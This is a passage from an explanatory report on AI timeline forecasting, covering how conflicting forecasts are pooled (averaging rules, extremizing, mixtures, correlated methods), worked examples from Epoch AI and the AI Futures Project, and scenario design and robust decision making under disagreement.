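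The questions may also have resolved too soon to provide much evidence about 2100. A participant's single best crux would typically have removed only 5% of their uncertainty if they were concerned and 10% if they were sceptical. Different priors could also explain this, because one event won't do much to change the mind of someone with a strong prior. Of the three explanations, different priors and distrust have the most direct support. The third, timing, probably makes both harder to overcome, because so little evidence arrives before the larger question resolves.

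Stalemates like this also occur outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* describes a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group said they had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did, which is useful even if nobody abandons their theory.

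Shared questions can also fail to capture a disagreement when people think about a subject in different terms. The blog post *all forecasting is conditional forecasting* suggests putting your own probabilities into the other person's model. If the result is close to your own forecast, you can both describe the problem in that model's terms. If it's far off, you can look for what the model leaves out. People can already do this for timelines with the AI Futures Project's model, which Kokotajlo and Lifland have each run with their own parameters.

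### AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

The best-known exchange about timelines was less formal. In a 2025 essay, "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations are slow to adopt new technology. In November 2025, they published a joint article in the magazine *Asterisk* with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, describing what the two groups agreed on.

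They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it were built and deployed in the near future. They expected AI to reach top scores on most existing benchmarks soon, but accepted that it might still fail at everyday tasks and that strong AGI might not arrive this decade. They also agreed that nobody has solved how to align AI with human intentions, and that governments need to be able to follow what the industry is doing.

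Knowing what would change forecasters' minds helps in choosing which evidence to look for. Since both sides expected high benchmark scores, such scores shouldn't bring their forecasts closer together. Whether AI can do ordinary work reliably, without someone checking it, is a better candidate for a crux.

But they stated their agreement in words instead of probabilities, so nobody can calculate how much resolving any crux would narrow the gap between their forecasts. Both sides could give a probability that strong AGI will exist by 2030, and forecasts of economic growth with and without it. If their conditional forecasts matched, they would be like Alice and Bob, disagreeing about only one question, which is whether strong AGI will exist by 2030. If Narayanan and Kapoor still expected slow growth after strong AGI, adoption would be a second crux.

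Kwa and Lifland's debate about uplift was narrower but got further in one respect, because they ended with a specific measurement to argue about and a deadline of the end of 2026 for checking it.

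## Combining forecasts into one distribution

Some disagreements remain after every attempt to resolve them. Anyone who needs a single forecast then has to combine the conflicting ones by a stated rule, which is called pooling. The usual rules can give answers that differ by a factor of three, and the right choice depends largely on how much evidence the forecasters share.

### Four rules for a single probability

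Suppose three forecasters give a milestone a 2%, 20% and 70% chance of arriving by some date. The simplest rule is to average the probabilities:

arithmetic mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

Another rule averages the odds, o = p / (1 − p), by multiplying them and taking the nth root:

geometric mean of odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

The three odds are 0.0204, 0.25 and 2.33. Their geometric mean is 0.228, which is a probability of 18.6% (0.228 / 1.228). The median is simply the middle forecast. Extremizing takes a pooled forecast and moves it away from 50%, by raising its odds to a power greater than 1:

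extremized odds = (pooled odds)^a

| Rule | Pooled forecast | Assumption that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 30.7% | One forecaster has the right model, and nobody knows which |
| Geometric mean of odds | 18.6% | Everyone has the same evidence and reads it with some random error |
| Median | 20% | Everyone has the same evidence, but a few may have made large mistakes |
| Geometric mean, extremized with a = 1.5 | 9.8% | Each forecaster has some evidence that the others lack |

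The first two rules differ most in how they treat forecasts near 0% or 100%. If the lowest forecast fell from 2% to 0.02%, the arithmetic mean would hardly move (from 30.7% to 30.0%), but the geometric mean of odds would drop from 18.6% to 4.7%. That drop is reasonable if the forecaster has good grounds for such an extreme number, but it's a serious weakness if they only meant "very unlikely". With the geometric mean of odds, a single forecast of 0% also makes the pooled forecast 0%, regardless of the other forecasts. The median stays at 20% in both cases.

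The geometric mean is simpler to update on new evidence. If a report doubles every forecaster's odds, the geometric mean of those odds also doubles, so the forecasters get the same answer whether they pool before or after reading it. With the arithmetic mean, the answer is 39.9% if they read the report first and 46.9% if they pool first, unless the weights change too.

Extremizing makes sense because people with different evidence should be more confident together than any of them is alone. If two doctors each run a different test and each puts the chance of a disease at 80%, the chance given both results is higher than 80%. If both have read the same test result, their combined estimate should stay at 80%.

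In a simple model, the right exponent follows from how much the evidence overlaps. If the forecasters all start from even odds, and their evidence is equally accurate and has normally distributed errors, then:

a = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between any two forecasters' errors. (It is unrelated to the ρ that describes how labour and computing power substitute for each other.) If ρ is 1, the exponent is 1, which leaves the geometric mean unchanged. If ρ is 0, the exponent is n, so we should multiply the odds from the three forecasters above, which gives 1.2%. The exponent of 1.5 is right if ρ is 0.5.

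Starting from even odds is a strong assumption, though. If the three had all started from a 5% chance, an average of 18.6% would mean that their evidence had raised the probability of the milestone. Extremizing should then move the forecast up, away from 5%, rather than down, away from 50%, and the same exponent gives 32%. The direction of the adjustment depends on the starting point, and there is no agreed starting point for AGI by a given year.

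The Good Judgment Project, which competed in a forecasting tournament on world politics from 2011 to 2015, could choose its extremizing exponent by testing which worked best on questions that had already resolved, but nobody can do this for AGI. Most evidence about AI timelines is public, which is a reason to extremize only slightly or not at all.

### Pooling whole distributions of dates

Timeline forecasts are usually distributions over dates, and people pool those in two main ways. A mixture averages the probabilities for each date. Quantile averaging averages the dates for each probability, so the pooled median is the average of the medians, the pooled 90th percentile is the average of the 90th percentiles, and so on. With F(t) for the probability of arrival by date t, Q(u) for the date at which that probability reaches u, and w for the weight on the first forecaster:

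mixture: F(t) = w × F₁(t) + (1 − w) × F₂(t)

quantile averaging: Q(u) = w × Q₁(u) + (1 − w) × Q₂(u)

The two methods give very different results when there are two opposed camps. Suppose an early camp expects AGI in 2029, with a standard deviation of two years, and a late camp expects it in 2055, with a standard deviation of ten. Both distributions are normal and have equal weight.

| | Early camp | Late camp | Mixture | Averaged quantiles |
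|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | 69% | 0.6% | 35% | 2% |
| 2035 to 2048 | 0.1% | 25% | 13% | 76% |
| After the start of 2060 | 0% | 31% | 15% | 0.1% |
| Median | 2029 | 2055 | 2033 | 2042 |

Quantile averaging gives a 76% chance to a period in which neither camp thinks arrival is likely. It also gives almost no chance to very early or very late arrival, although each camp takes one of these possibilities seriously. The mixture keeps both possibilities because it treats the camps' forecasts as competing accounts, one of which may be right.

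The mixture has a weakness too, because its median is sensitive to small changes in the weights. There is little probability between the camps, so the pooled cumulative curve is almost flat there, at close to 50%. Lowering the early camp's weight from 50% to 45% moves the median from 2033 to 2042. Anyone who pools two opposed camps should therefore report the probabilities for several dates instead of relying on the median.

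Quantile averaging is better suited to forecasters who agree about most things and differ by something like random error, such as two people with medians of 2030 and 2032 and distributions of similar width. It also gives one person's tail a lot of influence. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the 90th percentile for the Automated Coder is October 2070 for Lifland, April 2030 for Kokotajlo and January 2050 for Halstead, which average to spring 2050. If Lifland had kept his December 2025 figure of 2085, the average would be 2055, even though his forecast would differ only for events more than four decades away.

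A forecast with a 20% chance that AGI never arrives has no 90th-percentile arrival date, so quantile averaging doesn't work. A mixture can still include such a forecast.

### Why an average of good forecasts is too cautious

A forecaster is calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time. Ranjan and Gneiting proved in *Combining Probability Forecasts* (2010) that averaging calibrated forecasts doesn't produce a calibrated forecast unless the forecasters always agree.

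Suppose two forecasters start from even odds, and each has an independent source that is right 80% of the time. Each then gives a calibrated forecast of either 80% or 20%. When both say 80%, the combined odds are 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or a probability of 94%, but the average of their forecasts is 80%. When both say 20%, the event happens 6% of the time, so the average is too cautious in both cases.

The general proof is short. Write q for the weighted average of two calibrated forecasts, and Y for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Then:

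average of q × (Y − q) = w × (1 − w) × average of (p₁ − p₂)²

If q were calibrated, the left side would be zero. But the right side is positive whenever the forecasters sometimes differ, so events happen more often than q predicts when q is high and less often when it is low. Gneiting and Ranjan later extended the analysis to whole distributions. A mixture of calibrated distributions that differ is too wide, so it overstates the chance of very early and very late dates.

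This is an argument for extremizing, but only if the forecasters are calibrated. If they are overconfident, averaging their forecasts produces a less confident one, which may be about right. Nobody knows whether people who forecast AGI are calibrated, because AGI hasn't arrived. The theorem therefore doesn't justify narrowing a mixture of AI timelines, although it does show that a mixture isn't automatically the safe choice.

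### Where weights come from

All these rules allow unequal weights. Statisticians have three well-known ways of calculating them from data.

Bayesian model averaging starts with a prior probability for each model and multiplies it by the probability that the model gave to what then happened:

weight of model k = P(model k) × P(data | model k) / total for all models

Bayesian model averaging assumes that one of the models is right, so as data accumulate, nearly all the weight goes to a single model. Stacking drops that assumption and picks the weights that would have made the pooled forecast most accurate on data the models hadn't seen. Two flawed models can both keep substantial weights if they make different mistakes.

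Roger Cooke's method, usually called the classical model, weights experts by how well they do on test questions. Experts give ranges for the question of interest and for perhaps ten or more test questions, whose answers the organisers know and the experts don't. They usually state their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, so about 90% of the true answers should fall within a calibrated expert's ranges. An expert's weight is a calibration score multiplied by a score for how narrow the ranges are, and experts with very poor calibration get no weight.

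None of this works well for long-range AI forecasts, because there are too few outcomes to test them against. AGI will arrive at most once. Models can be tested on nearer events, but models with very different long-range forecasts often give similar near-term forecasts.

For example, a year of data is barely enough to tell whether each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less or 10% more time than the last. If measurements are typically off by a factor of two, even a result that exactly matched the faster view would only move an even prior to 55–45 in its favor. Further measurements would help less than independent ones, since METR would make them with similar tasks and methods.

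With a single outcome, stacking gives all the weight to whichever model assigned that outcome the highest probability, which could be luck. Cooke's method could weight forecasters by how well they predict next year's benchmark scores. That track record is useful for near-term forecasts, but someone who has a good one may have no special skill at forecasting the 2040s. So forecasters who pool AI timelines mostly set the weights by judgement.

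### Epoch AI's weights in 2023

The best-documented early example is Epoch AI's 2023 review of ten forecasts of AGI or of transformative AI, roughly meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Five forecasts came from models and five from people's overall judgement. Staff estimated how likely each model's assumptions and methodology were to be essentially accurate. Epoch scaled each person's estimates to add up to one, then averaged them across staff.

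| Model | Basis | Weight | By 2050 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Computing power that nature needed to produce intelligence | 0.50 | 47% | 2052 |
| Semi-informative priors | Research so far as a series of failed attempts | 0.28 | 11% | After 2100 |
| Phase transitions | Past changes in how economies grow | 0.16 | 8% | After 2100 |
| Insights-based model | Rate of major discoveries | 0.03 | 8% | After 3000 |
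| Whole brain emulation | When computers could simulate a brain | 0.03 | 25% | 2064 |
| Pooled | Weighted arithmetic mean | | 27% | 2089 |

Epoch combined the five judgement forecasts using a weighted geometric mean of odds. Samotsvety, a forecasting team with a strong record, had the largest weight, 0.40, and a median of 2043. Metaculus had a weight of 0.23. The pooled median was 2045, more than 40 years earlier than the models' pooled median.

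Epoch's choice of rules fits the assumptions described above. The models were rival accounts of what drives AI progress, whereas the people who made the judgement forecasts had seen much of the same evidence, including some of these models. Ajeya Cotra, for example, wrote the biological anchors report, and the judgement forecasts include a personal forecast she based on the same model. Pooling the two groups into a single number would have counted her model twice.

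Epoch warned that the pooled result for the models was sensitive to the weights, and "even more so" to the method of pooling. This is true of the median. The weighted average of the five medians would be after 2100, partly because the insights-based model, with 3% of the weight and a median after 3000, raises the average by at least 28 years compared with a model whose median matched that of biological anchors. The weighted median of the five medians would fall between 2052 and 2064.

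For the chance by 2050, the weights matter more than the averaging rule. Recalculating from the table gives 29% with the arithmetic mean (Epoch's 27% presumably differs because it fitted smooth curves) and 24% with the geometric mean of odds. But the weights from just the first three staff members listed give results from 26% to 41%, mainly because their weights for biological anchors range from 0.42 to 0.83. For the judgement forecasts, both rules give 57% because those forecasts were much closer together.

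These numbers are now only of historical interest. They show that a careful procedure can do little when the inputs differ widely and nobody can test them. The weights measured how much a small group trusted each model in 2023, and one model supplied about four-fifths of the pooled probability for 2050.

### The AI Futures Project's three methods

The AI Futures Project changed its weights within months. In April's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) still called METR's time horizon trend the best individual piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding. By August, the group had added coding uplift and revenue as alternative methods, and each forecaster weighted the three methods and combined the results in a mixture.

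Uplift got the most weight. According to a reader's comment under the AI Futures Project's update, the group's website showed a weight of 49.9% for uplift in Kokotajlo's forecast. The AI Futures Project favors uplift because it is clearer how much uplift an Automated Coder would provide than what time horizon or revenue it would have, and because uplift seems to grow more steadily with effective compute than time horizons do. Time horizons are easier to measure than uplift, and they measure coding ability more directly than revenue does.

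The weights seem sensible. METR's Thomas Kwa had already found that changing one parameter of the time horizon method could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder by two decades, which is a good reason to rely less on that method. The case for using revenue is weaker. The group found that revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but acknowledged that revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power companies use to serve customers. Readers objected that a company can sell more AI without getting closer to AI that makes human coders unnecessary.

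All three methods gave similar dates, which the group called "somewhat encouraging". Kokotajlo was struck that they had independently given basically the same answer. He also compared the methods' dates with the pace of actual events, which seemed to be moving at about 75% of the speed in *AI 2027*. That would put the Automated Coder in mid-2027, or in early 2028 if the speed was 60%. He took the agreement as a reason to be slightly more confident than his model implied.

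The mixture couldn't have made that adjustment for him. Mixing three identical distributions gives the same distribution again, however independent the methods are. Extra confidence is justified only if the methods could easily have disagreed, and there are several reasons to doubt that:

- All three use the same model of how fast effective compute grows. They differ only in how they work out the level an Automated Coder requires, so if the model's growth in computing power is too slow, all three dates are too late.
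- The same person chose the inputs to all three. Kokotajlo says he didn't work out the results in his head first, but the group admits that its members may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland looked at the results of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift parameters.
- The data overlap. Anthropic's staff surveys and the company's revenue both informed the estimates, and growth on the same capabilities index links them to dates.
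- The comparison with *AI 2027* isn't independent either, because Kokotajlo and Lifland helped write that scenario, and estimated uplift is one of the things they used to measure its speed.

Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, made the opposite adjustment. His model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought these figures were too confident and reduced them to 60% and 80%, partly to allow for things the model might have missed.

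### How many forecasts three related forecasts are worth

The same formula that gives the extremizing exponent also gives the effective number of independent forecasts. If n forecasts are equally accurate and any two have errors with correlation ρ:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Forecasts | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.7 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.9 | 1.25 | 1.07 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.7 | 1.37 | 1.10 |
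| 100 | 100 | 3.3 | 1.42 | 1.11 |

Nobody has measured ρ for the AI Futures Project's three methods, but 0.7 seems plausible given how much the methods share. At that value, the three forecasts would be worth 1.25 independent ones, and averaging them would reduce the typical error by 11%. Averaging three independent forecasts would reduce it by 42%.

Agreement between correlated methods also gives no information about the errors they share. If each method's error has a standard deviation of three years, then at ρ = 0.7 the shared part has a standard deviation of 2.5 years and the separate part 1.6. Three matching dates suggest that the separate errors are small, but the shared error still has a standard deviation of 2.5 years.

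Climate scientists have studied this problem in more depth, because dozens of research groups run climate models and many share code or methods. Pennell and Reichler, in *On the Effective Number of Climate Models* (2011), compared the errors of 24 models in simulating the climate of the twentieth century and found that they were equivalent to only about eight independent models. By the formula above, an average correlation of just 0.09 would produce that reduction. Some models from different institutions also had similar errors.

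In 2017, Reto Knutti and colleagues proposed a way to weight climate models for both accuracy and independence. A model gets more weight when it matches observations well, and less when other models closely resemble it. If a model has an exact copy, each gets half the weight the model would have had alone, so adding the copy doesn't change the pooled forecast.

Timeline forecasters can't use the first half of this method because there are no observations of AGI to match. They can more easily use the second half by grouping related models into families, giving each family a weight and dividing it among the members. For example, Kwa's model and the AI Futures model belong in the same family because they share many inputs and assumptions. Suppose three closely related models give a milestone a 60% chance and an unrelated one gives it 20%. Weighting the four models equally gives a combined chance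 of 50%, while weighting the two families equally gives 40%.

### The shared miss in November

The AI Futures Project's methods agreed with each other, but the project was still greatly surprised less than three months later. By Lifland and colleagues' calculation, METR's report on Anthropic implied that AI was making AI progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. METR had estimated that progress was about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that about 80% of the increase was due to AI. Even Kokotajlo's model, the most aggressive of the three forecasters' models, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November.

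METR's estimate could be wrong. METR wouldn't have been surprised by an overall acceleration as low as 1.3, which would put AI's contribution at only about 1.24. But if 1.7 is close, all three methods predicted progress that was too slow, and Kokotajlo was wrong to take extra confidence from their agreement.

The group's November update again uses several methods, and they agree again:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher | Main evidence or assumption |
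|---|---|---|
| Straight-line growth in research taste | July or September 2027 | Recent pace of progress |
| Labour uplift | Mid-2028 | What staff report about their own productivity |
| Automation levels | Late 2027 | Anthropic's record of how much of its R&D AI does |
| Uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 | The recent speed-up and, for the later date, staff reports |
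| Tom Davidson's simple model | Some time in 2027 | Software progress that can sustain itself |
| AI Futures model, filtered | February 2027 | Only simulations that match METR's estimate |

Most of these methods rely on METR's estimate, Anthropic's own data or staff self-reports, so they support 2027 less strongly than they appear to. If METR has overestimated Anthropic's progress, several of the dates are too early for the same reason.

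Other forecasters have the same problem. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls the METR report the most influential new evidence behind the recent alarm. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic to produce it. If ten people shortened their timelines after reading it, an average of their forecasts combines ten interpretations but relies on one source for the central fact. thezvi's forecast is a little more independent because he had mostly revised it before the report, though he also relied on what AI companies said.

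A different kind of evidence is therefore much more useful than another forecast of the same kind. With ρ at 0.7, adding a fourth related forecast to three others raises the effective number from 1.25 to 1.29. Adding an equally accurate forecast with unrelated errors raises it to 2.25, if that forecast gets 44% of the weight instead of a quarter.

The writer Ramez Naam points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that many prominent forecasts rely on METR's time horizon concept and data. Using figures published by OpenAI and Google, he argues that the tasks AI can handle in everyday research are much shorter than benchmarks suggest, and that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than such forecasts predict. His data on real work inside companies could be misleading in their own way, but they come from different companies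 and different kinds of tasks than METR's evidence from Anthropic, so they are unlikely to be wrong for the same reasons. A pooled forecast should therefore give them more weight than another extrapolation of Anthropic's progress.

### When a single number helps

A pooled probability is most useful when a decision depends only on how likely something is. Suppose a precaution costs $25 million and would prevent a loss of $100 million if a milestone arrives by 2030, so it is worth buying if the probability is above 25%. For the three forecasters at 2%, 20% and 70%, the arithmetic mean is 30.7%, which justifies buying, while every other rule gives a figure below 25%. If the buyer thinks one of the three is right and can't tell which, the arithmetic mean is the correct choice, because multiplying it by the $100 million loss gives the average of the losses the three forecasters expect. Anyone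 who publishes a pooled probability for this kind of decision should also state the rule used to calculate it.

Pooling can't correct for differences in what the forecasts are predicting. Epoch AI warned that its ten forecasts defined AGI or transformative AI in different ways. Likewise, the AI Futures Project's forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown and Metaculus's don't, so their average would not be a forecast either with that assumption or without it.

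A single number also hides whether it is worth waiting for more evidence. Two forecasters who both say 50% have the same average as one who says 5% and one who says 95%. Suppose the milestone would cause a $100 million loss, which a $30 million precaution would prevent. At 50%, buying the precaution now is better than doing nothing in both cases. But if one of the two opposed forecasters is right, and evidence next year will show which, the buyer could wait and buy only if the 95% forecast is right. The expected cost would then be $30 million if the 95% forecast is right and $5 million if the 5% forecast is right. That averages $17.5 million if each is equally likely to be right, provided the milestone doesn't arrive in the meantime and the precaution still works a year later. When both forecasters say 50%, waiting may not help because there may be no disagreement for new evidence to settle.

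The disagreement between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts is useful information. One reader of the August update found it odd that they published separate forecasts, and said that if the two couldn't persuade each other, there was little reason for anyone else to update. Another replied, more persuasively, that it was interesting in itself that people with similar information expected such different speeds. The three forecasters gave the Automated Coder a 50%, 60% and nearly 90% chance of arriving by January 2030, which averages to about two-thirds. The average is a reasonable summary for someone who has to be ready by then. It is much less useful to someone deciding whether to fund a 20-year research programme, who needs to know that Kokotajlo thought such a programme would almost certainly finish too late and that Lifland gave a 10% chance to dates after October 2070.

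## Designing scenarios and choosing under disagreement

When forecasts still conflict, a planner can look for a plan that works tolerably well whichever forecast turns out to be right, rather than averaging them. This requires a set of scenarios, which are internally consistent descriptions of possible futures, and a way to compare plans across them.

### How to build a set of scenarios

Most scenario projects follow similar steps. The organisers list the drivers that could shape the future and keep those that are important and uncertain. An important driver whose course is fairly clear can take the same form in every scenario, and a driver that makes little difference doesn't need its own scenario. The organisers then combine the possible outcomes, throw out combinations that contradict themselves, and write a story for each of the few that remain. Finally, they name signs that would show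 which scenario is unfolding.

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) shows how quickly the number of possible scenarios can fall. For the first edition, in 2023, the office chose five drivers with two extreme outcomes each, which makes 32 combinations. Checking the outcomes against one another left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

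The new edition has six drivers and deliberately leaves out any action by the UK government. This is a sensible rule for testing policies, because a scenario in which the government has already solved a problem can't show what happens if it doesn't.

### From 25 parameters to ten endings

*Advanced AI* (2025), by Özcan, Juijn and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, presents five scenarios for the future of AI. The centre has published an unusually full account of its method.

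Staff began with 25 parameters that could change high-stakes decisions about AI (the published lists name 22). They then dropped those that were mainly causes or consequences of the others. Job losses went because they depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes, and a global recession went because it matters mainly through its effect on AI investment. Nine parameters remained:

1. AI agents reliably do simple office tasks.
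2. AI can speed up AI research at least threefold.
3. Guardrails prevent large-scale misuse.
4. Developers know how to align AI that is too capable for people to supervise.
5. The United States is less than a year ahead of China.
6. One developer is at least a year ahead of all others.
7. Anyone can download a very powerful model.
8. The US and Chinese governments race each other with huge AI projects.
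9. At least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, China and the EU, sign a binding agreement to restrict AI development.

Each of these either happens or doesn't, so there are 512 combinations (2^9). Staff cut the number by ruling out certain pairs and triplets, and they describe four. They ignored cases where AI can't speed up research and there is no alignment method, since less capable AI poses less risk. They ruled out a clear front-runner alongside a narrow US lead unless there is an international agreement. They left out cases with powerful downloadable models but no large-scale misuse, and they considered a US–China race unrealistic unless AI can speed up research.

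If these were the only exclusions, 210 combinations would remain. Most of the reduction to about ten stories therefore came from grouping similar combinations, which depends on someone's judgement of which differences matter.

Some of the exclusions are questionable. A Chinese developer with a two-year lead would satisfy both the fifth and sixth parameters as the centre defines them, so excluding that combination removes futures in which China is far ahead. Governments might also start racing to build AI that can do research before any such AI exists.

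The most important omission for policy is a future in which downloadable models are harmless. The centre accepts that this future is plausible but left it out because it thought misuse was more relevant to policymakers. Anyone who tests a ban on downloadable models against these scenarios will see only futures in which the models do serious harm, so the ban will look better than it should.

Staff at the Centre for Future Generations then revised their scenarios with the help of 20 outside experts. The staff had assumed, for example, that an arms race would lead to open conflict, but some experts thought a long standoff was possible, so the Arms Race scenario now has both endings. The final set has five scenarios (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off), each with two endings.

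The centre also projected two quantities for each scenario that can serve as signs of which one is unfolding. One is the computing power used in the largest training run, which initially grows by between 2.5-fold a year in the Plateau and 3.5-fold in Take-off. After a year, the fastest scenario is only 40% ahead of the slowest, and outsiders' estimates of training compute are probably too rough to distinguish them that soon.

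The other sign is the score on RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research skills, which starts at 0.75 in 2024. It rises by 0.05 to 0.1 a year if progress is gradual and by 0.2 to 0.25 if it is fast. After three years, the score is at most 1.05 with gradual progress and at least 1.35 with fast progress, a much clearer difference. But the centre expects AI to reach the test's practical ceiling before a score of about 1.7, so the score would stop distinguishing the two cases soonest if progress were fast.

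### A single story or a small set

*AI 2027* follows one path in great detail. Such detail forces writers to work out how each step would cause the next, and it gives critics specific claims to dispute. It can also help people who are building a larger set of scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations, for example, took ideas for its parameters from an earlier story that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. But a planner who prepares for only one story doesn't know how the plan would do in any other future.

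Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) instead try to cover the range of possibilities. Their OECD paper, *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, has four scenarios: progress stalls at about the 2025 level, slows, continues, or accelerates until AI matches or surpasses people in most or all cognitive abilities. They give the evidence for and against each and conclude that none can be ruled out. Most of the nine experts they interviewed expected one of the two middle scenarios, but all nine thought a wide range was plausible.

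A small set like this is easy to remember and makes the extremes harder to ignore, but its labels can go out of date quickly. In "Progress Continues", by mid-2030 AI has a 50% success rate on software tasks that take a person 24 days. This assumes that METR's time horizon keeps doubling at the long-run rate, about every seven months. The Government Office for Science reports a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. If that doubles every four months, as in the more recent data, it will reach 24 days in 2027. "Progress Continues" therefore assumes much slower progress than the recent trend.

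Two scenario sets can also cover different ranges of outcomes. In the UK office's slowest scenario, AI in 2030 is still substantially more capable than AI in 2026, so a department that uses only that set won't test its plans against a stall. The UK scenarios also generally assume that more capable AI spreads faster, so they barely cover Narayanan and Kapoor's view that adoption could stay slow even as capabilities grow.

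The sets aren't independent either. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, were among the experts who commented on the Centre for Future Generations' drafts, and Hobbs and Docherty also contributed. So if the same future appears in several sets, that is only weak evidence that it is likely.

### Scenario discovery

In the two designs above, people write the scenarios first and then test a plan against them. Scenario discovery, which the RAND researchers Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert set out in 2010, starts with a plan. An analyst decides what counts as failure, runs a model many times with widely varying inputs, and looks for a simple description of the runs in which the plan fails to use as the scenario.

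Suppose a safety programme needs five years to finish and fails if a milestone arrives first. The milestone requires 20 doublings of the time horizon and, as before, each doubling takes g times as long as the last. The table shows the months until the milestone, with failures in bold.

| g | First doubling takes 4 months | 5 months | 6 months | 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | **35** | **44** | **53** | 61 |
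| 0.95 | **51** | 64 | 77 | 90 |
| 1 | 80 | 100 | 120 | 140 |
| 1.05 | 132 | 165 | 198 | 231 |
| 1.1 | 229 | 286 | 344 | 401 |

One description of the failures is "g is 0.95 or less and the first doubling takes six months or less". Six runs fit it, including all four failures, so its coverage (the share of failures it includes) is 100% and its density (the share of its runs that are failures) is 67%. Restricting it to g = 0.9 raises the density to 100% but lowers the coverage to 75%. With more inputs, a computer has to search for good descriptions, and an analyst weighs coverage against density to choose one.

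If g is 1 or more, the programme finishes in time at any of these starting speeds, so its managers should pay most attention to evidence on whether doublings are getting easier. Four of the 20 runs failed, but this doesn't mean the chance of failure is 20%, because the analyst chose the runs to cover the range, not to reflect how likely each one is.

Scenario discovery can find only the failures that its model can produce. This model has no governments, for example, so it will never show a new law cancelling the programme. People who write scenarios by hand can easily include such events. The two approaches therefore work well together, with a model for the drivers that forecasters can quantify and written stories for the rest.

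### Detail and probability

Every detail that an author adds to a story makes the whole story less probable, or at best leaves its probability unchanged:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, if A happens) ≤ P(A)

If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the ones before, the chance that all ten happen is only 11%.

Readers tend to judge detailed scenarios more likely, because details supply causes and make events easier to imagine. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely a Soviet invasion of Poland and a break in relations were. The second group gave a higher probability, even though both events together can't be more likely than one of them.

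The story can be useful even if the full version is unlikely. People preparing for rapid automation of AI research need to know the probability of the whole class of futures that the story illustrates, which can be far higher than 11%. They mostly don't need to know which company will automate the research first or in which month.

The OECD, the UK office and the Centre for Future Generations all decline to give probabilities for their scenarios. Hobbs and colleagues think the future of AI is too uncertain to assign them, and the centre wanted readers to consider each future and the decisions leading to it instead of asking which was most likely. Assigning probabilities that add up to 100% also requires scenarios that cover every possibility without overlapping, but the UK scenarios can overlap and the OECD's aren't exhaustive.

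Readers can still end up using probabilities when a set of scenarios leaves them out. The UK set has two scenarios with slower progress, two with continued progress and one with a take-off. An official who gives all five equal attention is in effect using weights of 40%, 40% and 20%, which nobody chose. It is better to give probabilities for a few clearly defined events that distinguish the scenarios, such as whether AI will at least triple the speed of AI research by the end of 2028. It also helps to calculate how likely a scenario would have to be to change a decision.

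### Robust decision making

Robust decision making is a method for choosing a plan when people can't agree on probabilities. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND set it out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts test several plans against many futures and use methods such as scenario discovery to find where a promising plan fails. They then change the plan to deal with those failures and test it again. A robust plan does reasonably well across the plausible futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

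Regret is one way to measure this. A plan's regret in a scenario is its loss minus the smallest loss that any available plan would have had there. Take an organisation with three plans for advanced AI, whose losses (in any unit, such as millions of dollars) include both the cost of preparing and the damage from being unprepared:

| Plan | Early arrival | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 20 | 20 | 30 |
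| Prepare in stages | 35 | 25 | 15 |
| Wait | 100 | 40 | 10 |

The smallest losses in the three columns are 20, 20 and 10. Subtracting them gives the regrets:

| Plan | Early arrival | Middle | Late | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Prepare in stages | 15 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Wait | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80 |

Preparing in stages has the lowest maximum regret, although it isn't the best plan in any column. A planner who instead wants the smallest worst loss would act now, because the worst loss from acting now is 30, compared with 35 from preparing in stages. The two rules lead to different plans, so the planner has to choose a rule even without probabilities.

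Now suppose there are two forecasters. One gives early, middle and late arrival probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60%, and the other gives them 50%, 30% and 20%. Multiplying each loss by its probability and adding up gives the expected losses:

| Plan | Forecaster who expects late arrival | Forecaster who expects early arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 26 | 22 |
| Prepare in stages | 20 | 28 |
| Wait | 28 | 64 |

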